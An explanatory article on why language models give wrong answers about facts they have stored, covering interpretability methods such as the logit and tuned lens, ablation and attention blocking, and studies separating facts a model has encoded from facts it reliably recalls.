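# Failed recall and wrong retrieval as causes of language model errors about known facts

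## How a language model stores and produces a fact

A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Training on a very large body of writing stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the model can often state those facts without looking anything up. It can also hallucinate, which here means giving a wrong or unfounded answer to a question that has a definite answer. Some hallucinations concern things the model never learned. Others occur even though the same model answers correctly when the question is worded differently.

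*On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving Isaac Barrow, the seventeenth-century English mathematician. When prompted with "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, correctly answered mathematics. When prompted with "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued with "not clear from the provided biographical information", although the prompt contained no biographical information.

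Researchers write this fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). The correct answer shows that the model has the triple in some form. With the other wording, the model may have failed to recall the fact, or it may have retrieved something else.

Failed recall means that the stored right answer never becomes a leading candidate for output. In wrong retrieval, something the model has stored about the subject leads it to the wrong answer. If Llama had said "theology", wrong retrieval would be the natural suspicion, because Barrow also wrote on theology. In a selection failure, the right answer is a leading candidate but the model outputs another one. Failed recall and wrong retrieval can occur together, since a strong wrong association may keep the right answer from becoming a leading candidate. Telling these three errors apart requires examining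 the model's internal activity while it answers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a text, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and repeats the computation.

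A wrong answer produced by sampling may be an unlucky draw, so Jiang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Most experiments follow only the first answer token, because it largely determines which answer the model gives. For example, a sentence that has begun with "not clear" is unlikely to end in "mathematics". *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses this in a test that supplies the first token of the right answer and leaves the model to produce the rest.

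Between the text and the scores lie the layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each token enters as a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and every layer updates it. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. For a token at position i, the update at layer l is

x(i, l) = x(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where x is the hidden state, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m is the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The running total is the residual stream.

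Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Several heads do this at once, each with its own weights. The MLP processes each token separately. Many researchers think of it as a memory in which one matrix detects a pattern and a second matrix adds the information associated with it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". The MLP at "Jordan" responds to the full name and adds facts about the player, and an attention head moves them to the last token.

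Because the residual stream is a sum, a later layer can counter an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels or outweighs it. An answer can therefore be the leading candidate two thirds of the way through the layers and still not be the final output. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's hidden state into scores for the next token.

### Reading a hidden state with a lens

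The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as the final one:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) · W

Here h is the hidden state, Norm is the model's own rescaling step and W is the unembedding matrix. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains the result as the prediction the model would make if no further layer added anything. Repeating this calculation at every layer gives a curve for each token, which shows whether "mathematics" rises or stays flat.

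This works reasonably well on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top reading in more than half the layers was often the input token, not a plausible next word. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words, by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens fails partly because different layers represent the same information in different ways, and W fits only the last layer's representation.

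Their tuned lens adds a translation step for each layer, a matrix A and a vector b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The resulting readings are much less biased and predict the output much better. Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, an accurate one should favour the wrong token on a prompt that ends in an error, regardless of what else the hidden state contains.

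A low reading for the right answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The clearest evidence of this comes from cases where the model answered correctly. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) used a projection of the logit-lens type to read the hidden state at the end of the subject's name, just before attention fetched the answer from there. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average, yet the model went on to produce it. The fact may also be at a token the study doesn't read, since most lens studies read only the last one. And a token can rank high even when its probability is small, so Jiang and colleagues counted how often a token ranked first or in the top five as well as plotting its probability.

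### Ablation, attention blocking and probes

In ablation, a researcher switches off part of the model by setting the output of one attention or MLP block to zero at a chosen layer and position, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls after the remaining layers run. Activation patching, a related method, overwrites a hidden state with one from a different prompt. A large fall is good evidence that the part mattered, but the part may have mattered even if the fall is small, because other parts can take over. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two 8-billion-parameter models and found a second working set of layers for about 80% of facts. The result also depends on how the researcher disables the part. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho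 and colleagues (2025) replaced the output of the single most influential attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B with its output from a corrupted prompt. This removed only 8% of the measured effect, while the same operation on an MLP layer removed 84%. Zeroing attention in five consecutive early layers instead did substantial damage.

Attention blocking stops information from passing directly between two token positions while leaving the processing at each position in place. Before the softmax that produces the attention weights, the researcher sets the score between the two positions to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero at that layer. If the answer's probability then drops sharply, the prediction depended on information passing between those positions. Some of that information may already have passed at earlier layers, so Geva and colleagues blocked several consecutive layers at a time,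 nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It computes w · h + b for a hidden state h and classifies it by comparing the result with a threshold. Training fits w and b on labeled examples, such as right and wrong answers. High accuracy on new examples shows that the hidden state contains information correlated with the label, but not that the model uses that information. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can pick up features unrelated to the model's performance. In *From Parameters to Answers*, for example, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent various countries lie in. The difference between one requested country and another was readable in early layers, but altering it had a detectable effect on the answer only in later layers.

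### The three steps of a correct answer

The standard account of recall comes from Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements with the object left off. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" is the prompt for the triple (Beats Music, owner, Apple).

In the early layers, the MLP blocks add associations with the subject at the token "Music", the first position with access to the whole name. Most of these associations are irrelevant to the question. Geva and colleagues took the 50 tokens that scored highest at this position and checked how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.

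An error can start here if "Apple" is missing from the enriched state or is too weak for later layers to use. This would be the simplest form of failed recall. The state can also contain wrong associations, which could lead to wrong retrieval. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Meanwhile, information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token, "by". When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject instead lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject's information does. Awkward wording could cause an error at this step. "Apple" may be fully available at "Music"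 while the last token represents the relation too vaguely to retrieve it. Or the last token may represent a slightly wrong relation, such as founding instead of ownership, and the model then retrieves a true fact that answers a different question.

In the upper layers, the last token attends to the enriched subject and extracts the object. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last token had the eventual answer as its top-scoring word, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. The extraction depends on the enrichment. When the upper attention blocks were given a subject state from an early layer instead, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Attention heads store some of the facts, as well as the MLPs. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some attention head held the link between subject and object in its parameters.

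Extraction can also pick up a different attribute, which is another case of wrong retrieval. A selection failure can happen even when extraction succeeds, if "Apple" reaches the last token alongside a rival and the remaining layers add more to the rival. All of these possible failures are inferred from the design. Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their experiments explain how recall succeeds but don't show which of these failures actually happen.

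### How far the account has held up

The overall sequence of steps has held up better in later research than the claims about where each step happens. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes much the same sequence as the "canonical picture", with the refinement that several mechanisms make additive contributions. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the attention-blocking experiment on English and non-English prompts and found that information about the subject and the relation reached the last token in layers 10 to 20 in both.

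Early MLPs play the leading role in some model families but not others. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models. GPT models and most Llama models matched the 2023 account, but in Qwen models, and in most DeepSeek models distilled from Qwen, early attention layers contributed much more than expected. They could not say why. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot run these tests on the leading commercial models, whose weights are not public.

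Enrichment also seems to happen across several layers rather than in one place. Hochman and colleagues traced prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, removing layers from the processing of the name until the model no longer answered correctly. Processing of the name finished early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the older account. But it typically needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In 44.5% of the Llama cases, the finished state was not enough on its own, and the intermediate states along the path were needed too. There are also backup routes through deeper layers, but it is unknown whether the model ever uses them when no layers are removed. These results suggest that a name could be partly processed, which would make "stored but not recalled" a matter of degree.

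Wei and colleagues tried to separate a model's request for a fact from the content that request retrieves. In Qwen, interfering with the request in earlier layers changed the answer, but interfering in later layers had less effect, as the answer then depended more on content already formed. This is consistent with the request retrieving the content. But Gemma showed the pattern only in part, and Llama had no sustained stretch of layers where the request had an effect, so the division may not apply to language models in general.

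The three steps describe a single pass through the network, with no reasoning beforehand. When a model reasons first, it makes a new pass for each token, and the tokens it has already written become part of the input to later passes. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that Gemini-2.5-Flash recalled answers better after related facts had appeared in its reasoning, and that supplying those facts helped even with reasoning switched off.

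Some facts have more than one stored answer. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct answer. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, put a year in front of such prompts and followed its influence through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Information about the year reached the subject's tokens in the early to middle layers. It also reached the last token directly from the middle layers on, where upper MLP blocks turned it into a preference for one answer. Patching the subject's state from one year's prompt into another's strengthened the first year's answer, weakened the second's and left the subject's other answers nearly unchanged. Correct recall of such facts already involves choosing among stored answers, so a rival answer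 active inside the model is not, on its own, evidence of an error.

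## What counts as a known fact that the model gets wrong

An error counts as getting a known fact wrong only if there is evidence that the particular model knew the fact. It isn't enough that the fact is widely known. A model is more likely to have stored a widely covered fact, because it appears more often in training data, but even models of similar size know different things. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) compared three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) on two collections of general-knowledge questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair answered reliably, both models answered about 80% reliably on TriviaQA and only about 60% on Natural Questions.

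### What makes an answer wrong

Studies also differ in what they count as an error. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of Llama-2's wrong answers by hand and found that just over half named the wrong thing. The rest were either irrelevant or uncertain, as when the model replied that Isaac Barrow's field was "not clear". The proportions were nearly the same for obscure and famous subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Only an answer that names something can be a wrong fact retrieved from memory, so studies that count uncertain replies as errors will tend to find more failed recall than studies that exclude them.

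Automatic marking can also make right answers look wrong. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of texts) and seemed to get wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply rather than the fact. The same problem can affect any test that compares answers across prompts. Simhi and colleagues, for example, let the model write five tokens and look for an exact match, so a model that gives a bare answer under one prompt and begins with a preamble under another could look as if it had lost the fact.

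### Right under at least one phrasing

Jiang and colleagues use the most lenient test of knowledge. They wrote several prompts for each relation in CounterFact, which produced over 30,000 prompts, and treated a fact as known if the model answered at least one prompt about it correctly. A wrong answer to another prompt about the same fact is then a known-fact hallucination. They reason that it's hard to establish what a model doesn't know, whereas a right answer is evidence that it has memorised the fact.

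How good that evidence is depends on the odds of guessing. Suppose the question is which continent a country lies in, and a model with no idea picks one of six continents at random each time. Over four independent phrasings, its chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.52

so it passes the test about half the time. Almost every such pass would come with at least one wrong answer, and the pair would enter the data as a known-fact hallucination although the model knew nothing. With a hundred equally likely answers, the chance of passing falls to about 4%.

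Real guesses aren't independent, because a model that doesn't know the continent may make the same guess however the question is worded. If it always does, its chance of passing is one in six, and it produces no contradictory answers that could be mistaken for a known-fact hallucination. The lenient test is weakest when a relation has few possible answers, such as continents or playing positions, and the model's guesses change with the wording. Guessing can also work when there are more possible answers, since "mathematics" is a fairly easy guess for a seventeenth-century scholar's field.

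### Right every time

A stricter approach is to ask the question several times and require every answer to be right. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) treated a question as known if all of a model's answers were correct and as unknown if all were incorrect. Simhi and colleagues used six answers per question, one from greedy decoding and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens more than ordinary sampling does.

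If none of the six answers is right, the case is classed as HK−, a hallucination without the required knowledge. If all six are right, the model counts as having high knowledge of the fact, and the prompt is then changed, for instance by adding a fictional scene or wrong answers to other questions. A wrong answer under the changed prompt is HK+, a hallucination despite the knowledge. HK+ errors made up 4% to 24% of the high-knowledge cases, depending on the model, the questions and the change of prompt. In one HK+ case, Gemma-2-9B first gave "pentahedron" as the term for a solid with five flat faces, then switched to "pentagon" under a prompt that asked for factual and precise answers.

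Lucky guessing is a much smaller problem here, since six random guesses among six continents would all be right about once in 47,000 attempts. But repeating one prompt mainly measures how consistent an answer is, and a consistent answer may just be the model's default. A model that outputs "Africa" whenever it is uncertain will pass for every African country.

A model may have some knowledge of a fact labeled HK−. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a single rival 90%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which cuts the right answer's chance to about 1.2% per sample. All six answers would then miss it about 94% of the time, and the fact would count as unknown. Yet 10% may be far more than the answer would get if the model had learned nothing about the subject. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence for this possibility. Its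 experiments used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers, which improved direct recall without supplying new facts. The model had apparently already given a small probability to some answers that greedy decoding never produced.

Simhi and colleagues also exclude every question with between one and five right answers, because causes are harder to separate there. This gives them a fairly clean set of HK+ errors but limits what the set can represent. When the right answer and a rival are nearly tied under the ordinary prompt, the question would usually fall in that middle range and be excluded, even though such ties are an obvious place to look for selection failures.

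Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to give the model part of the answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* tested 16 open models this way. Giving them the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. The paper notes that this alone doesn't show that the models had stored those facts, because the token itself gives information about the answer. For example, a model that knows only the names of the continents can complete "Eu" as "Europe".

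### Encoded and known as separate properties

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two tests for each fact. One asks whether the model has the fact stored at all, which they call encoded, and the other asks whether the model gives it reliably, which they call known. Both tests rest on the same grade. The model answers a question eight times, Gemini-2.5-Pro marks the answers, and the grade is

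g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly right, evasive and unverifiable answers count as neither. Three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four evasions therefore give a grade of 0.75. The model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. The reply about Barrow's field would probably count as an evasion here, although Jiang and colleagues count it as an error.

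To test encoding, Calderon and colleagues recreate the text in which the model probably met the fact. For example, a Wikipedia passage about the Scottish band Love and Money gives the year and city of its founding, names three founding members and stops at "along with bassist". The model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second task keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a direct question. Passing either task is enough:

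encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the passage

To test knowledge, they take the passage away and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and two run in the reverse direction and ask which band Paterson helped to form. The model has to pass them all:

known: g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four questions

Requiring a majority of eight answers to be correct filters out scattered guesses well, though habitual guesses can still pass. Someone choosing at random among six continents would get five or more of the eight right only about 0.5% of the time.

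The requirement to pass all four questions is strict. If a model passes each question 93% of the time, and the results are independent, it passes all four 0.93⁴ ≈ 75% of the time. About a quarter of the facts would then count as not known, even though the model fails only 7% of the questions.

The two rules would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge even if the passage made no difference, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model passed each of the six prompts for 90% of facts, independently. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them. Real results for the same fact are surely correlated, which shrinks this effect, but some of the measured gap must come from the difference between the rules.

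### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The encoding test would overstate what a model has stored if the model could work out the answer from the passage, whose median length is about 100 words. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues used a selection prompt that rejects completions such as "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa", which requires no knowledge of Airlink. Only 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers passed further checks. They also switched off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it might let the model derive a fact it hadn't stored.

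The best evidence that these precautions worked is that Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, passed the encoding test for only 14.3% of the facts when given the same passages, so competent reading alone isn't enough to get the answer from most of them. A larger model could still infer more answers by combining the passage with other information it has stored. For instance, it might have no stored link between Paterson and Love and Money, but have stored that he was a Glasgow bassist of the right period. Passages about facts from after a model's training would test this directly, because the model could only get those answers by inference.

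A model may also have memorised the passage as a string of words, and be able to finish the sentence without being able to recall the fact when asked an ordinary question. Calderon and colleagues count this as encoding. Finishing the sentence shows that the answer is in the parameters in some form, which is what "encoded" means here. It doesn't show that the model could have given the answer to a differently worded question.

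The encoding test seems to miss few facts that a model knows. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of the facts failed the test even though the model knew them without thinking. Allowing the model to think added at most about another 3% of the facts, and some of those answers may have been inferences.

### How much recent models store and recall

Calderon and colleagues applied these tests to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, each with and without thinking. Each fact had ten prompts: the two encoding tasks, the four questions and four multiple-choice versions. Eight answers to each prompt gave about 4.5 million responses in total. The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for eight of the models. The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because they omit a few facts that counted as known with thinking even though the model had failed the encoding test.

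| Model | Neither encoded nor known | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
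| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Thinking reduced that failure rate to 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main obstacle to accuracy in such models.

The conclusion looks right in direction, but the size of the gap depends on the definitions. The imaginary model that passed each prompt 90% of the time, with or without a passage, would count as encoding 99% of the facts and knowing 66%, not far from GPT-5's 95% and 62%. The 26–34% is therefore the share of facts that a model doesn't give reliably across four questions, and it can include facts that the model sometimes gives in answer to an ordinary question. Random errors can't explain the whole gap, because the failures are disproportionately on reversed questions and rare facts.

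Faulty questions could also inflate the count of recall failures, since even a model with perfect recall would fail them. The team examined 237 facts where four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 of them. They found three errors in a further sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had answered wrongly. Faulty questions therefore probably account for only a small part of the gap.

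Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model neither encoded nor knew fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that it encoded but didn't recall directly rose from about 14% to 40%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at accessing it. But their figures also show that larger models recalled more of what they had encoded, from about 6% for the 1B model to 24% for the 4B, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. The number of encoded facts that the model didn't recall still rose because storage grew so much.

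Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.2, for example, encoded and recalled slightly less than GPT-5. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the study written for Google Research that August, still covers the same 13 models, none newer than Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. How far recall has improved in later models is an open question.

### Rare facts and popular ones

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. They infer that frontier models usually store rare facts but have difficulty retrieving them. Earlier research had mostly attributed errors about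 rare facts to a failure to store them.

The gap in percentage points between popular and rare facts understates how much popularity affects encoding, because encoding rates near 100% have little room to vary. Encoding failed for 0.5% of the popular facts and 5.5% of the rare ones, an elevenfold increase. Direct recall failed for 15.4% of the encoded popular facts and 36.7% of the encoded rare ones, about 2.4 times the rate. Rarity still strongly affects whether Gemini-3-Pro stores a fact, but storage failures are now so uncommon that recall failures account for most of the errors. In smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B, the encoding gap is also much larger in percentage points.

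Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appeared in training, and even the least-viewed subjects here have a Wikipedia page. Within those limits, obscurity is no longer good evidence that a frontier model lacks a fact. The shares could be quite different for material outside Wikipedia, such as local records or specialist literature.

### Two questions about any error

When there is good evidence that a model has stored a fact, wrong answers about it can be classified by two yes-or-no questions. Did the right answer surface, meaning that it became a leading candidate for output at some point? Is the wrong answer based on something the model has stored about the subject? All four combinations of answers are possible, so there are four kinds of error.

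| | Wrong answer rests on a stored association | Wrong answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer did not surface | Failed recall with wrong retrieval: asked for Greenland's national animal, a model says "Arctic fox" and "polar bear" never becomes a leading candidate. | Failed recall alone: a model says that Isaac Barrow's field is "not clear", and "mathematics" stays low throughout. |
| Right answer surfaced | Selection failure with wrong retrieval: several spellings of "Saint Basil's Cathedral" lead between them, but the model outputs a token that probably begins "Moscow". | Selection failure alone: "mathematics" leads in the middle layers, but the model still says that Barrow's field is "not clear". |

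The evidence is stronger for some of these examples than for others. For the Barrow error in the top row, Jiang and colleagues found a consistently low probability for "mathematics" with both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and the model's reply contains no information about Barrow. A lens can miss a fact that the model has recalled, but this is a reasonable example of failed recall.

The Arctic fox answer is a real error by Llama-3.1-8B, which answered "polar bear" to another of Simhi and colleagues' prompts. They report only the two answers, not what happened inside the model. Arctic foxes live in Greenland, so it is plausible that the model stored an association between the two, but the error's placement in the table is an assumption.

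In the cathedral example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), the first tokens of the accepted names had a combined probability of 0.501. The most probable of these, "Saint", had 0.244, while the wrong token "Mos" had 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, so it chose "Mos" even though the right answer was more probable overall. Whether the right answer counts as having surfaced can therefore depend on whether a researcher compares individual tokens or the combined probability of each answer. The cathedral is in Moscow, so an association is likely, but the probabilities alone don't establish one.

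The remaining Barrow example is invented to fill the cell, but Jiang and colleagues observed something like its first half in another case, where the right answer gained probability in the middle layers and later layers suppressed it.

Researchers can test for surfacing with a lens or, for the final layer, by reading the output probabilities. Testing for association requires an intervention, such as blocking attention to the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) classifies a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if it depends strongly on the model's representation of the subject, and as an unassociated one otherwise. This dependence doesn't quite prove that the model has stored an association. An Italian-looking surname may push a model towards "Italy" even if the model has stored nothing about the person.

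Other classifications divide errors differently. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 24 models, separates missing knowledge from knowledge errors, and both from errors in reasoning or in following instructions. *HACK* (2025), a later scheme from Simhi's group, classifies errors by whether the model has the required knowledge and how certain it is of its answer. Certainty is separate from the two questions in the table, because a model could be just as confident in "Arctic fox" whether "polar bear" had been a close second or had never been a candidate.

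## The case that the stored fact is not recalled

On this view, when a model gets a known fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but fails to recall it because of how the question is worded, and it outputs something else that fits the sentence. Jiang and colleagues reached this conclusion in 2024 from experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat. Later findings support it. Models answer some questions correctly once they can reason first, and a model can recognise some right answers that it almost never produces.

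### Two prompts for one fact

Jiang and colleagues paired each prompt that Llama answered wrongly with a prompt about the same triple that it answered correctly. Both prompts ask for the same fact, so the obscurity of the fact can't explain why only one of them failed. The team then applied the logit lens and the tuned lens to the last token of each prompt and plotted three curves across the 32 layers:

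- The successful curve follows the first token of the right answer in the prompt that worked.
- The failed curve follows the same token in the prompt that didn't work.
- The hallucinated curve follows the first token of the wrong answer in the prompt that didn't work.

For Isaac Barrow, the successful curve tracks "mathematics" after the prompt that ends "in the field of", and it climbs at about the same depth under both lenses. The failed curve tracks the same word after the prompt that ends "It is", and it stays low throughout. The hallucinated curve tracks "not", the first token of the model's reply, "not clear". Under the logit lens this curve stays near zero until close to the final layer, but under the tuned lens it is high from the first layer onwards. Little information about Barrow can have reached the last token by the first layer, whereas "not" is a common word after "It is". The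 reply therefore looks like a default, given because "mathematics" never became strong enough to displace it.

Averages over each relation show a similar contrast. Under the tuned lens, right answers mostly appear around layer 20, while wrong ones are visible earlier. Under the logit lens, a right answer becomes readable in the later layers and remains so, but a wrong one appears only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues infer that successful recall passes through an extraction point near layer 20, and that wrong answers are guesses from the early layers that bypass this point and persist to the output. A simple classifier can use the differences between the curves to tell most right answers from wrong ones.

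The paired prompts concern the same fact but differ in grammar. After "in the field of", the name of a field is almost the only natural continuation. After "It is", a correct answer could begin "the field of mathematics", so its first token would be "the". Jiang and colleagues allowed for this when marking answers by accepting the right answer anywhere in the first ten tokens, but the curves follow a single token. A low reading for "mathematics" after "It is" may therefore partly reflect how the model tends to continue that phrase.

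### How often the right answer came up

Jiang and colleagues also ranked the tokens with the logit lens. The table shows how often each kind of token ranked first or in the top five before the output layer.

| | Right answer, successful prompt | Right answer, failed prompt | Wrong answer, failed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 78% | 31% | 68% |
| In the top five | 93% | 57% | 93% |

To get these figures, the team calculated the share of prompts in which the token ranked first at each layer, took the highest share for each relation, and averaged those peaks over all the relations. The share of failures in which the right answer ranked first at any layer could therefore be considerably higher than 31%. If the right answer ranked first in 30% of failures at layer 20 and in a different 30% at layer 24, the peak would be 30%, even though the answer had ranked first at some point in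 60%.

The lens also misses some recalled answers. Even on prompts the model answered correctly, the right token ranked first in only 78% of cases at the best earlier layer. If the lens missed recalled answers equally often in the failures, the right answer would have led in about 0.31 / 0.78 ≈ 40% of them at the peak layer. This correction is rough, because a recalled answer that the model doesn't give may be weaker, and harder to read, than one it does give.

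The right token was in the top five in 57% of the failures, which seems to fit the conclusion even less well, but a place in the top five doesn't always show that the model recalled the fact. One of the relations is the continent a country belongs to, and any prompt that asks for a continent will probably put several continents near the top. "Europe" could be among them for a European country even if the stored fact contributed nothing. A fairer test would compare the right answer with equally plausible wrong ones. If "Asia" reached the top five just as often for European countries, the 57% would be weak evidence of recall.

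Given these results, failed recall is a good explanation for many of the errors, perhaps most. In a large minority, however, the right answer was probably the leading candidate for a while, so those errors would be selection failures.

Failed recall also doesn't rule out wrong retrieval. In the hand count of errors, 109 of the 204 tabulated cases named a wrong entity, 57 were irrelevant and 38 were uncertain (the sample size in the text is 200). A wrong entity could be something the model has stored about the subject or a guess that would suit almost any subject, such as "English" for someone's native language. The curves can't separate these two possibilities, because a lens shows how prominent a wrong token is but not where it came from.

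### Where recall seems to break down

Jiang and colleagues measured how much each attention and MLP block directly raised or lowered a token's score at the last position. In successful prompts, both kinds of block raised the right answer's score, especially around layer 20. In failed prompts, they also raised it to some extent, but MLP blocks near the end of the model then lowered it and raised the wrong answer's score.

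The late suppression is hard to explain by failed recall alone, since an answer that was never recalled wouldn't need suppressing. Jiang and colleagues' explanation combines the two stages. The model processes the question poorly in the early layers and extracts too little in the middle ones, so the right answer is too weak to compete once the late MLP blocks favour something else. The averages probably also mix errors in which extraction failed with errors in which it succeeded but later layers undid it.

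Their evidence for poor early processing comes from ablating one block at a time in just over 200 pairs. Early processing of the subject's name mattered a great deal in successful prompts and very little in failed ones, so they infer that the model had made little use of the name when it failed. However, in failed prompts the effect on the right answer's probability is almost guaranteed to be small. If "mathematics" already has a probability near zero, ablating a useful block can't lower it much further.

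The model's design also limits how much the processing of the name can explain. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden states at a name depend only on the name and the words before it. Two of the prompts for field of work begin with the subject: "Isaac Barrow's domain of work is" and "Isaac Barrow works in the field of". The two texts are identical up to the end of "Barrow", and so are the hidden states. If one of these prompts succeeded and the other failed, the difference would have to come from later processing, such as how the model represented the relation or extracted the answer. The stored information might still be so faint that the model can use it with one wording and not the other.

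The three curves and the module results describe one model from 2023. More recent evidence for failed recall comes from larger models and shows what happens when a model has more opportunity to find the answer.

### Answers that thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues looked at facts that models had stored, according to their encoding test, but didn't give reliably when asked directly. Models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of these facts when allowed to think before answering. For GPT-5, 33.7% of facts were in this group, and thinking recovered 21.5 percentage points, or about 64% of the group. Thinking helped with only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. This is the pattern one would expect if thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

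Some of the difference would appear even if thinking gave no special help with stored facts. A fact counts as known only if the model answers all four questions about it correctly, so a stored fact may have missed that standard because of a single wrong answer. The model will usually get all four wrong for a fact it never learned, so many more answers would have to change before that fact counted as known.

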